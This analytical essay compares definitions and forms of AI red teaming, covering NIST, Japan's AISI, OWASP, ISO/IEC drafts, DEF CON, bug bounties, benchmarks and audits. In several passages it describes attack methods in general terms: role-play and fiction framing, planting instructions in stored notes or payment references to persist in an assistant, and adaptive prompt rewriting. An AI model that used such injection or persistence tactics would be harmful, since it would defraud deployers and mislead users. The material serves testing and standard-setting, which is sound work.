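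The definition from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, requires an attacker, or at least an attacker's point of view. The institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, first published in September 2024 and updated to version 1.10 in 2025, is for people who develop or provide AI systems. In a companion document, the institute describes red teaming as a way for developers and providers to evaluate how well the measures against a system's risks work "from an attacker's perspective".

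The guide covers a broader range of harms than this definition suggests. The Japan AI Safety Institute includes both safety and fairness in its idea of AI safety, and it lists inaccurate output alongside misuse among the concerns that led it to write the guide. A chatbot can be unfair or inaccurate without anyone attacking it. A tester who follows the definition closely would look for ways an attacker could cause these failures, and could miss those that happen without an attack.

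Microsoft's red team deals with the difficulty by separating the tester from the person the tester imitates. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes each test partly by its "actor", who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intentions. In either case, the tester is trying to make the product fail. At the bank, a tester might play a confused pensioner who means no harm, and ask about overdraft fees in several muddled ways that seem likely to make the assistant give advice that would cost the pensioner money.

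"Adversarial" can therefore describe either the questions or the method of testing. DeepMind's 2022 experiment used an adversarial method, although many of its questions were harmless. A definition that requires hostile questions would exclude much of that experiment. A definition that requires only a deliberate search for failure would include it, but would exclude a routine check that the assistant gives the right opening hours.

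### Finding flaws and testing safeguards

The purpose of red teaming under the order was to find flaws, whereas under the Japanese definition it is to evaluate the measures already taken against them. Most exercises do both. For example, a successful attack on the bank's assistant reveals a flaw and shows that a safeguard did not work. If a system has no safeguards, an exercise can only find flaws. Attacks on the plain language model in Anthropic's 2022 study revealed what such a model would do and gave the researchers a baseline for the safer models, but they could not show whether a countermeasure worked.

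NIST included both purposes when it addressed generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its general guidance on AI risk, describes exercises that identify potential adverse behaviour, work out how it could occur and stress-test safeguards. The profile calls AI red teaming an evolving practice, so a loose definition is reasonable. It repeats the order's remarks about controlled environments and collaboration with developers almost word for word, and that wording remains in the profile although the order is no longer in force.

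Developers tend to add a further purpose, discovering what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, defined red teaming that year as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and "infrastructural threats". The last phrase covers weaknesses in the computers and networks around a model, including those that could let someone steal the model. The Forum's definition is therefore broader than the popular picture of people typing prompts into a chatbot.

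OpenAI went further in the 2023 announcement of its Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts it could call on for tests. It said people used the term for many ways of assessing risk, including exploring a model's capabilities, stress-testing safeguards, using language models as attackers, and advising on the severity of a known vulnerability. That describes usage accurately but sets almost no boundary. An expert who estimates the damage a colleague's finding could do is giving useful advice, but under the Forum's definition he would probably not be red teaming, because he is not probing anything.

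### Who does it, and where

NIST's security glossary gives the strictest definition. It defines a red team as an authorised group that works in an operational environment, meaning on the organisation's real systems, to show what damage an attack could do and which defences work. This definition excludes uninvited hackers and hired experts who try prompts on a copy of a model in a laboratory.

Under NIST's profile for generative AI, almost anyone can take part in red teaming. Participants can be specialists in fields such as medicine or members of the public, whose main qualification is their own experience of the world. An exercise can mix the two, or have an AI system work with human testers. NIST says that testing can happen before or after release, although the profile concentrates on the period before. This definition would include the thousands of people who tested chatbots at DEF CON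 in 2023, whom another NIST definition would exclude. The two don't contradict each other, because NIST wrote them for different readers, but the phrase "the NIST definition" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

In the Japanese definition, the users of the method are people involved in developing and providing AI systems. This phrase is probably a description of the guide's readers, who will often hire others to do the attacking, and not a rule about who may be a red teamer. Read literally, it would exclude an independent researcher who attacks a commercial chatbot without the company's help.

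OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, describes a practice much closer to cyber red teaming. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the ways in, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Persistence means keeping access after the first break-in. For the bank's assistant, it might mean planting an instruction in a customer's stored notes, which the assistant then reads in every later conversation. OWASP applies the method to models, applications and agents, and wants it to evaluate safety and robustness as well as security, though the persistence phase would be of little use to a tester who only wants to know whether a chatbot will insult people.

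The table sets out what each definition covers. "Open" means that the definition does not settle the point.

| Definition | What is tested | Purpose | Adversary | By whom | Harms | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | AI system | Find flaws and vulnerabilities | Usual, not required | Mostly dedicated red teams | Harmful outputs, undesirable behaviour, misuse | Often controlled, with developers |
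| NIST security glossary | An enterprise's security | Show the effects of attacks and what works in defence | Required | Authorised, organised group | Security breaches | Operational environment |
| NIST generative AI profile | Generative AI model or system | Find adverse behaviour; stress-test safeguards | Open | Public, experts, or people with AI | Adverse behaviour and outcomes | Often controlled; before or after release |
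| Japan AI Safety Institute | AI system and its safeguards | Evaluate the safeguards | Attacker's perspective required | Developers and providers | Failures of safety, fairness and security, among others | Open |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI systems and products | Identify harmful capabilities, outputs and threats to infrastructure | Open | Open | Harmful capabilities and outputs; attacks on infrastructure | Open |
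| OWASP | Models, applications, multimodal interfaces, agents | Evaluate security, safety and robustness | Implied by the phases | Open | Security and safety failures | Linked to defensive operations |
| OpenAI (2023) | AI systems | Discover capabilities, test safeguards, judge risk | Open | People or language models | Open | Open |
| Microsoft's red team | Generative AI products and models | Probe safety and security | Hostile or ordinary user | Specialist team | Safety and security harms | Mostly whole products, as in real use |

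### Which differences matter?

Some of these differences are only wording. A "structured testing effort", a "structured process" and a "methodology" would all include a planned exercise and exclude an employee casually typing insults at the assistant, but none of the definitions makes clear how much structure is enough. "Flaws", "vulnerabilities" and "adverse behaviour" have different meanings in a security textbook, where a vulnerability is usually something an attacker can exploit. The order used the first two terms more broadly and gave discriminatory outputs as an example, so its definition covers them. The statement that testing is "often" in a controlled environment does not exclude testing elsewhere.

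Other differences affect whether an exercise counts as red teaming. Suppose the bank's staff ask the assistant 500 ordinary questions about fees and record the wrong answers. The order's definition could cover this, since it is structured testing to find flaws. The Japanese definition and NIST's security glossary could not, because no one is playing the attacker. Microsoft's practice would cover it if the staff had picked the questions to expose mistakes, but probably not if they had drawn them at random from last month's enquiries.

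Suppose the supplier, before giving its model any safety training, asks biologists to test whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers this as a search for harmful capabilities, and under the order, companies were expected to report such results. The Japanese definition is about evaluating safeguards, which the model would not yet have.

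A third team might try to steal the model by tricking one of the supplier's engineers into revealing a password. This is red teaming under NIST's security glossary and almost certainly under the Forum's definition. The order's definition is harder to apply, because it is debatable whether an engineer's lack of caution or a company's weak access controls are flaws "in an AI system".

Almost every definition in the table would cover a fourth exercise, in which a hired team plays the fraud ring and tries to get refunds out of the live assistant. This agreement on the central case probably explains why people can use the term for years without noticing that they disagree. The trouble starts at the edges, and companies do much of their testing there. When a developer reports that it has red-teamed a model, it may have done what the biologists did, or what the fraud team did, and each would be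 a proper use of somebody's definition. (When a law or contract adopts a definition, the choice also has legal consequences.)

### The planned international specification

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are preparing a technical specification (TS) that could settle some of the differences between definitions. It is ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7: Red teaming*. The two bodies use technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet agree on a full international standard.

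ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is responsible for the work. At its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, the committee agreed to create a series on the testing of AI, with only Germany abstaining (*Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). The resolution listed two parts, an overview and a part on verification and validation, which are checks that a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use. It did not yet include a part on red teaming.

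On 15 April 2025, an ISO/IEC committee registered a project to add a technical specification on AI red teaming to the 42119 series, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project page of ISS, the Serbian standards institute. The planned scope includes definitions for AI red teaming, the risks and attack vectors to consider, methods for planning and carrying out an assessment, procedures for recording and reporting findings, and advice on fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. The methods are to follow ISO/IEC 29119, an existing series on software testing, where appropriate.

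The guidance is to be "technology-agnostic" and to apply to all types of AI system. It would therefore cover systems that take no written instructions, such as a program that reads X-rays. CSET had complained that the popular use of the term left these systems out. The scope does not specify whether testers must imitate an attacker, although the mention of "attack vectors" suggests that the committee expects them to.

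The registration put the project at stage 20.00, when experts start writing working drafts. More than sixteen months later, in late August 2026, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the project's page at the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, which is an early stage. The draft must still go to the wider committee for comments and a vote. Until then, its definitions can change, and nobody can claim to comply with it.

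DIN lists the group responsible for the project as a joint one, with members from the AI committee and the committee for software and systems engineering. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a South Korean government laboratory, proposed the standard and supplies its editor, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The newspaper describes the method as an aggressive exploration of an AI system's safety. Its two examples are a user who gets round the system's protections and generative AI that gives incorrect information. The second example again need not involve an attacker.

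ISS plans to define terminology specific to red teaming in AI, but its published scope does not give any of the definitions. The committee could define a group, as NIST's security glossary does, or an activity, as the executive order did. If it defines a group, it has to decide whether a program that generates attacks by itself, like DeepMind's, is a member of the team or one of its tools.

### What the scope leaves open

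The published scope leaves open whether AI red teaming is meant only to identify vulnerabilities or also to measure something. The answer affects how a team would spend its time. For example, the message that gets a refund from the bank's assistant works once in a hundred attempts. A team that only wants to identify the weakness needs to see it once, and about 300 independent attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of doing so. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 attempts with the same message, and in that time the team could have tried many others.

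Measurement also requires the attack to stay the same, whereas a good attacker changes it as soon as something works. In DeepMind's experiment, the success rate rose more than tenfold because the researchers had trained the attacker, while the chatbot stayed the same. A figure from a red-team exercise therefore depends on the attacker as well as the system, though readers may take it for a property of the system alone. But if a list of vulnerabilities has no figures, the bank cannot tell whether its repairs have made an attack rarer.

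The scope is limited to AI systems, and it is unclear whether a model counts as one before anyone has built a product around it. If it does not, neither the supplier's tests of the model nor most of the published research would count as red teaming. But a model that someone can type to through a simple interface is arguably a small system already. A definition that covered only the model would also be too narrow, because it would exclude tests of the refund tool and its permissions, where the bank can lose money. Only a definition that covers both seems to fit current practice. Testers would then have to state which one they had tested, because the term alone would not make that clear.

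Part 8 of the series gives some idea of where the committee might go. It concerns the quality of systems that take text prompts and produce text, and it is to build on Part 7. Neither part was finished when ISO listed Part 8, too, at stage 20.00. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The proposal is deliberately limited to "AI safety red teaming" using prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker works out from a model's answers what it was trained on. The stated reason is that governments and companies now do most of their red teaming with prompts.

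The proposal also separates red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark compares a system with a target or criteria set in advance, while red teamers use their ingenuity to decide what to try and can adapt as they learn. This distinction favours using red teaming to identify vulnerabilities and leaving measurement to other tests. If the experts on Part 7 decide that red teaming should also measure, they will need to explain how it still differs from a benchmark, or the two parts of their series will be inconsistent.

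### One strict definition, or a broad term with types?

A strict definition would help people who have to rely on someone else's test. If the bank's supplier said it had red-teamed its model, the bank would know roughly what the supplier had done and could compare it with a rival's testing. Under a definition as loose as the order's, almost any organised testing qualifies, so the bank would learn little more than that somebody had looked for problems. A strict definition would also make it harder for a company to run an easy exercise and take credit for a demanding one. Buyers of cyber red teaming already have this problem, as The Cyber Scheme's complaint about wildly differing contracts shows, even though they have had decades to agree on terms.

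It is difficult to decide which practices should count as AI red teaming. A definition that requires an attack on an organisation's working systems excludes most tests of language models, including the studies that made the term popular in AI. If the definition requires prompts, as in the proposal for Part 8, it excludes model theft, which security specialists would consider an obvious job for a red team. People whose work is excluded would probably keep using the term, which would then have both an official and an everyday meaning. Products also change quickly. A 2022 definition centred on offensive text, for example, would not have helped a bank whose assistant can issue refunds.

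The alternative is to keep the term broad and require people to name the type. NIST's profile partly does this by distinguishing between tests by the public, by experts and by people working with AI. So does the proposal for Part 8, which adds words to the term to narrow its scope and leaves the wider meaning to Part 7. The bank could describe one exercise as prompt-based red teaming of the model and another as red teaming of the live refund system, and a reader would know from the names that the first could not have tested the payment software.

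Qualifiers are easily lost, however. When Singapore proposed Part 8, *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, an article in Smart Cities World, described red teaming as an exercise in which ethical hackers simulate cyberattacks, even though the proposal had expressly distinguished its own practice from that kind of cybersecurity testing. A marketing department could drop the qualifier just as easily.

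The better definition is probably strict about the method and broad about everything else. An exercise would count only if someone deliberately tries to make the system fail and chooses what to try with that aim, whether they play a fraudster or a confused pensioner. This would exclude the 500 questions that the bank's staff took at random from last month's enquiries, and the biologists' study if they only asked a cooperative model for help and marked its answers. Both are worth doing, and can be called "quality testing" and "capability evaluation". The definition would include attacks by people or programs on models, products and the computers that hold them, for any harm the owner cares about, provided the tester reports which of these the exercise involved.

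Some cases would still be hard to classify under this rule. The biologists might begin with plain questions and try to trick the model only when it refuses, and a program might rerun last year's successful attacks without choosing any new ones. The rule also wouldn't help a reader who sees only the word "red-teamed" in an advertisement. But it would preserve what the hackers, the war gamers and the chatbot testers have in common, and it wouldn't require a security team and a group of virologists to agree on what counts as harm.

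## Which kinds of AI testing count as red teaming?

Any definition of red teaming must account for what people already do under that name. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined this practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, using six exercises and 104 research papers. They found the exercises by searching for reports and news stories, and the papers by searching academic databases for "red-teaming", "jailbreak" and similar terms and following up references. The six exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a group of models at DEF CON in 2023.

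The exercises differed in purpose, access, testers and duration. One examined risks to national security, but a broad search for "harmful" behaviour was more common, and some early work on Bing Chat was an open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do. Testers usually reached the model through an interface, though some experts got a version without its safeguards. Some teams consisted of chosen specialists, others of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and others of language models. The crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two exercises ran for six or seven months before release.

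Every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers published examples of their findings in only half the cases, and readers often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. The sample is biased towards models that were released, because a company that cancelled a model after testing would be unlikely to publish a report.

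The papers varied just as much. Of these, 42 used AI to help write the attacks or judge the replies, 28 targeted a particular part or weakness of the system, such as its training data or its poor performance in less common languages, 20 relied on people, and 14 used a search program that altered a prompt until it caused a failure. Two-thirds dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Some assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the model's training.

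Feffer and colleagues say that researchers describe all these approaches as red teaming. The claim is a little weaker because their search also included papers on jailbreaks that may never have used the term. But Google had noticed the same problem. When NIST asked for public comments on the subject, Google complained that people often used "red-teaming" as a catch-all for AI safety testing.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, suggests that practice has still not settled. It reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which the testers' instructions varied. Some instructions did not say what counted as harm, while others listed categories with criteria for each. The two surveys had different rules for what to include, so the large share of automated work in the later one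 does not establish a trend toward automation. Both surveys also depend on published material, but an interview study of practitioners, *Organization Matters* (2025), found disagreement too. Staff at outsourcing firms described red teaming as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while a risk manager compared it to content moderation done in advance.

### Fixed sets of attack prompts

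The bank could buy a list of 1,000 attack prompts, send them all to its refund assistant overnight and have a program count the bad replies. Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, used a list of this kind in *Adversarial Robustness*. It had red teamers write 1,000 prompts on subjects such as hate speech and self-harm, and ranked models by how many violations they produced. The company retired the ranking in January 2025.

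This is arguably red teaming. The writers wanted the models to fail, and they used attackers' tactics, such as wrapping a request in fiction or claiming authority. Researchers also use the term "red teaming datasets", and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares several. But nobody is attacking the model when the list is run, because the next prompt is the same whatever the model replies. According to Scale AI, the red teamers wrote 91.5 per cent of the prompts without targeting any specific model, which means few were written in response to a model's resistance.

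Successful attacks often come from revising failed ones. In the 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues had a language model write attack prompts, which did not work when the researchers sent them to other models unchanged. The researchers then used a program that rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies, and got enough successes to compare different instructions. The same models would have looked much safer if the researchers had tested only the original prompts.

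Some makers of adversarial prompt lists avoid the term "red teaming". *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, presents 1,010 adversarial prompts, each with four to seven yes-or-no questions for automatic scoring. They call it an evaluation, although Scale's red team co-wrote the paper. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) also uses "evaluation" for its test of whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques.

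Running a finished list of prompts on a new model is not red teaming and could be called benchmarking. Writing the prompts can be red teaming if the writers try them on a system and learn from its replies, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022. A developer who runs the crowdworkers' published attacks on a new model is using a benchmark. This can be useful because a fixed list can show whether an update has brought back an old weakness.

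### The public challenge at DEF CON

Over two and a half days at DEF CON in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to expose flaws in eight language models. According to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Dark Reading's *DEF CON's AI Village Pits Hackers Against LLMs to Find Flaws* reported that each participant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges. One challenge was to get a model to make a potentially harmful claim about its qualifications, such as that it was a licensed therapist.

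The event produced over 17,000 conversations. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), sorts the challenges into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. The most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary use. Participants asked a model to play a role or write a story, or spoke with authority on a subject until it agreed with something false. The organisers concluded that innocent users could do the same by accident when chatting about their opinions and circumstances. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched the harmfulness of what they typed without escalating. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracy.

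These findings describe the eight models as a group. The data did not show which company's model wrote each reply. Comparing the systems by their number of successful attacks would not have been fair anyway, because some were research models with little safety training and others had extra layers of protection.

The challenge can reasonably be called red teaming because participants chose their own attacks and adapted them as they went along. Its weakness is that the organisers had chosen which failures to look for. A participant who noticed the assistant behaving oddly in a way that matched none of the 21 challenges had little reason to spend their limited time investigating it.

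Feffer and colleagues argue that whoever writes a red team's instructions has already limited what the exercise can find. In their 2026 study, they rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave them to an attacking model and launched 22,500 attacks on five targets. Instructions that named only a broad area, such as physical harm, or one precise harm led to more successful attacks than moderately specific instructions. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. These results support the researchers' view, though human testers may respond differently.

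DEF CON's organisers changed the format in 2024. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, participants worked on one model and looked for flaws missing from its *model card*, a document describing what the model should do. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) calls the event "less flashy and more procedural", with the emphasis on how to report a flaw. The new format was probably a better test of whether outsiders could find flaws the developer had overlooked.

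### Bug bounties and prize contests

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Suppose the bank offers $5,000 to anyone who shows how to get an undeserved refund from the assistant. The people who respond will behave much like a red team. They'll pick their own methods, drop the ones that fail, and perhaps find a route that nobody at the bank had imagined. The bank also has to review each report to decide whether to pay.

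The bank has no team with a plan, so it can't tell how many people tried, how hard they worked or which parts of the assistant they left untested. If a year passes without a report, the assistant may be secure, the bounty may be too small, or the fraud ring may be using a flaw it found instead of reporting it. A hired red team that finds nothing can still describe what it tried. It seems fair to say that bounty hunters do red teaming and that the bounty is a way of recruiting them.

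Prize contests give the organiser more control. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 language models acting as agents. The organisers specified 44 harmful behaviours and hid the models' identities. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, and paid out $171,800. As at DEF CON, the attackers could adapt but worked from a list someone else had written. Running the contest also gave the organisers a record of failed attempts, about 28 for every success. Bounties seldom provide such a record.

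### Capability evaluations and trials with novices

A capability evaluation like the biologists' questions about growing a virus needs no attack, but OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are harder to classify. Anyone can download this model's *weights*, the numbers set by training, and train the model further for any purpose. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), researchers acted as someone who had downloaded the weights. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using puzzles from hacking competitions.

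The altered model still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in biology and cybersecurity. The test resembled red teaming in that the researchers imitated an adversary with a specific kind of access, and the result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. But they measured the danger with set tasks, as in any capability evaluation, so the test is best described as a capability evaluation with an adversarial first step. Without that step, OpenAI would have tested only the version it was about to publish, which a determined misuser would have altered.

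A novice trial measures how much a model helps people who lack expertise. The organisers randomly divide beginners into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary sources such as web search, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The trial is better described as a controlled experiment on capability than as red teaming, although the beginners play the part of unskilled misusers, and this holds even if some of them jailbreak the model along the way. The comparison requires the organisers to treat both groups alike and keep the task fixed. A red team that saw the model helping with one step would drop everything else to pursue that step, which would ruin the experiment.

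The word *uplift*, meaning the extra help a model gives someone, causes confusion here because people also use it when no beginner is involved. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test from Scale AI and a US government centre of whether models assist with chemistry that could serve research or harm. The accompanying paper has "uplift" in its title, but the test, which Scale calls a benchmark, examines the models' answers, and nobody attempts the chemistry.

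### Audits

An auditor checks and reports whether a system, or the way an organisation runs it, meets criteria set in advance. At the bank, the criteria might require that the payment software reject refunds above $100 and that staff review a sample of refunds every week. The bank can meet both criteria while a fraudster collects $90 from each of 2,000 accounts, and an auditor who checks only those criteria has no reason to notice the danger.

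Security specialists distinguished red teaming from auditing long before chatbots. Feffer and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Wood and Duggan, who wrote that red teaming "is not an audit" and warned that treating it as one could reduce the information people share about weaknesses. An engineer who knows of a weak spot may point a red team towards it, but would hesitate to tell an auditor who will grade the department.

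An auditor may attack the system as part of an audit, and an audit criterion may require an independent red-team exercise. The exercise then provides evidence for the audit, but the auditor still has to judge whether the team did it properly. Feffer and colleagues recommend using red teaming and audits together with assessments of a system's wider impact, because each finds problems that the others miss.

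### Scale AI's cyber-misuse study

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a study published by Scale AI in November 2026, describes work that is partly red teaming and partly benchmarking. It explains how the company tests whether a model would help someone attack a computer system. The study defines this work as people with offensive-security skills trying, under controlled conditions, to get such help from the model before its release. Almost any definition of red teaming would include such testing.

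Their figures come from a narrower test. In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each was *single-turn*, meaning that the model received one message and gave one reply. Another language model judged the replies and recorded a violation if a reply was useful for attack rather than defence and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two stayed under 1 per cent.

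Most of the article describes a more elaborate scoring method. Graders first rate how harmful the request is without looking at the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look sinister. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. The two ratings together determine the severity. For example, writing a working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check his own code, but a critical one if he named a target. Testers also write four versions of a request on the same topic to see whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, since refusing to help a legitimate defender is also a failure.

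The prompt set can't test everything the article considers important. Oathout and colleagues point out that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so graders should score whole conversations, but the set contains only single messages. They also advise testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, and having cybersecurity experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. The violation rates, however, come from a language model's judgments of single replies.

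Scale has a commercial interest here because it does such testing for AI laboratories, businesses and public bodies. Its article serves as an advertisement. Scale opens it with a week of failures at Microsoft, US air traffic control and several banks, then concedes that neither a cyberattack nor AI caused them. The comparison also favours closed frontier models, whose makers are among the clients Scale says it serves. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason for an independent team to repeat the test, ideally with the same prompts and a different judge.

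The September test is a benchmark because it gave six models the same messages to make their results comparable. Scale's work with security specialists and coding agents is red teaming, provided the specialists are free to follow up what they find. The article puts both under one title, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the 44 per cent for the result of skilled attackers' best efforts.

### Four questions for sorting the cases

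Four questions help sort cases like these. Do the testers adapt to what they see? Is there a stated adversary? Can the testers find failures that nobody listed beforehand? Does someone have to act on the result? The table gives rough answers.

| Test | Adapts? | Stated adversary? | Unlisted failures? | Must someone act? | Best name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attack prompts | No | Sometimes | Hardly ever | Not usually | Benchmark |
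| DEF CON 2023 | Yes | Loosely | Within 21 challenges | No stated duty | Red teaming |
| Bug bounty | Yes | Not usually | If the rules allow | Owner must assess reports | Red teaming by those who respond |
| OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss | During training | Yes, a misuser with the weights | Hardly ever | Yes, on release | Capability evaluation with an adversarial step |
| Trial with novices | Participants do; the task does not | Yes, an unskilled misuser | Hardly ever | Depends on the sponsor | Controlled experiment |
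| Audit against set criteria | Little | Not usually | Not usually | Usually | Audit |
| Scale AI's 1,849 prompts | No | Yes | Hardly ever | Client decides | Benchmark |
| Scale AI's expert tests of agents | If the experts are free to | Yes | Yes | Client decides | Red teaming |

The most important criterion should be whether testers adapt to the system's responses, because this separates an attempt to defeat the system from a measurement of how it responds to a fixed list of inputs. A stated adversary makes a result easier to interpret, but some tests have none, such as when a tester plays a confused pensioner. The chance of finding unlisted failures is a matter of degree, because no brief lists every possible failure.

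Requiring that someone have a duty to act on the findings would be too strict a condition for red teaming, because it would exclude most academic work on jailbreaks, where researchers can report to the developer but can't make it act. It is still worth asking whether anyone has that duty, because an exercise may leave the system unchanged if nobody has to read its findings.

The answers can also change during testing. The bank's overnight run of 1,000 prompts is a benchmark. But an employee begins red teaming if she reads the replies the next morning, notices that the assistant makes concessions to customers who mention a bereavement, and starts making up bereavements to see how much money it will give away.

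## Why is assurance often given as the main purpose?

An employee who tests a bank's assistant by inventing bereavements to get refunds has to decide when to stop. One undeserved refund may be enough if the bank only wants flaws to repair, but she needs to do much more testing if the board wants to know whether it can safely offer the assistant to every customer.

An exercise like hers can serve four purposes: finding failures to fix, measuring how often or how easily the system fails, challenging the assumptions behind it, and giving someone outside the team grounds to rely on a claim. The board is asking for the last of these, which is called assurance.

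### Four purposes at the bank

If the employee is looking for failures to fix, she should try as many kinds of attack as she can. Once a message about a bereavement has got her a refund, she records it and tries something else, such as an instruction hidden in a payment reference. The bank can stop when new attacks reveal only trivial flaws, or when its engineers have more repairs than they can finish before launch. The testing achieves little without repairs, and these don't always follow. Feffer and colleagues found that when researchers told companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about vulnerabilities in their models, most of them persisted.

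Measurement takes more patience. The employee might send the same bereavement message a fixed number of times, or the bank might hire ten testers and record how many hours each needs to get a first undeserved refund. The bank should settle the number of attempts in advance, because a tester who stops as soon as an attack works will tend to overstate how often it works. In a 2025 blog post about a workshop on AI testing, CSET suggests testing a version without safeguards alongside the guarded one, to see how much difference the safeguards make. It also suggests comparing the prompts that defeat two versions of a model by counting the characters or words that differ. (The drafters of the ISO specification have yet to settle whether measurement belongs in red teaming at all.)

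People can challenge an assumption without typing a prompt. The bank assumes that its $100 limit makes the assistant's mistakes cheap, and a call-centre manager could challenge this in a meeting by asking what happens if 2,000 customers claim on the same night. Majumdar and colleagues, who put this purpose first, accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team raises, provided it knows about them. Such an exercise can end when the people responsible for the plan have changed it or explained why the challenge fails.

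For assurance, the bank has to start with a claim, for example that a customer with an ordinary login and no inside help cannot get more than $500 in undeserved refunds before staff notice. The testers need at least as much access, skill and time as that customer would have. They also have to record their failed attempts. Someone hunting for flaws would probably leave these out of the report, but they are much of what the board wants to read about. The testers stop when they have disproved the claim or put in the amount of effort that the board agreed beforehand would satisfy it.

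One exercise can serve several of these purposes, though they interfere with each other. If engineers repair the assistant on Wednesday, a failure rate measured on Tuesday describes only the version before the repair. A tester who abandons every unpromising route after ten minutes may find more flaws in a week, but she gives the board weak evidence about the routes she abandoned.

### The argument for assurance

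Suppose the red team gives the bank's chief risk officer a list of 37 successful attacks. She has to decide whether to launch the assistant, delay it or remove its refund tool. The list doesn't help her much, because she can't tell from it how long the attacks took to find, whether a real fraudster would bother with them, or how many others remain. An empty list might help even less, since she could get one either because the assistant was secure or because the red team hadn't tried. She could decide better with a claim, a threat model and evidence that capable people had tried hard to prove the claim wrong.

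Official definitions of AI red teaming do not give assurance as its main purpose. Executive Order 14110 referred to finding flaws. The Japanese definition comes closer, since it refers to evaluating safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer still. It criticises existing evaluations of safeguards, including large red-teaming exercises, for supplying "a patchwork of evidence that is often difficult to connect to real-world decisions". But it doesn't claim that assurance is the main purpose of red teaming.

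The emphasis on assurance seems to come mostly from how companies and governments talk about tests afterwards. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that developers often promote new products as red-teamed. OpenAI did so on the launch page of its video generator Sora in 2024. Gillespie and colleagues describe the effect as "a kind of reassurance" for the public, governments and investors, and add that the US government once spoke of red teaming as an important assurance of AI safety. The last point reads slightly too much into the government's executive order, which required developers to hand over their results, including bad ones, and did not accept testing alone as proof of safety.

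Reassurance is also easier to provide than assurance. Hearing that experts attacked the bank's assistant for a month may be enough to reassure a customer, but the chief risk officer needs to know what they tried and whether it worked.

### Precedents in computer security

Security specialists linked red teaming with assurance well before chatbots. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, calls its group the Information Design Assurance Red Team. The group examines systems as an adversary would, preferably while designers can still change them. Wood and Duggan, who worked at Sandia, warned in 2000 that red teaming is not an audit, so "assurance" in the group's name evidently did not mean assessing designs against a checklist.

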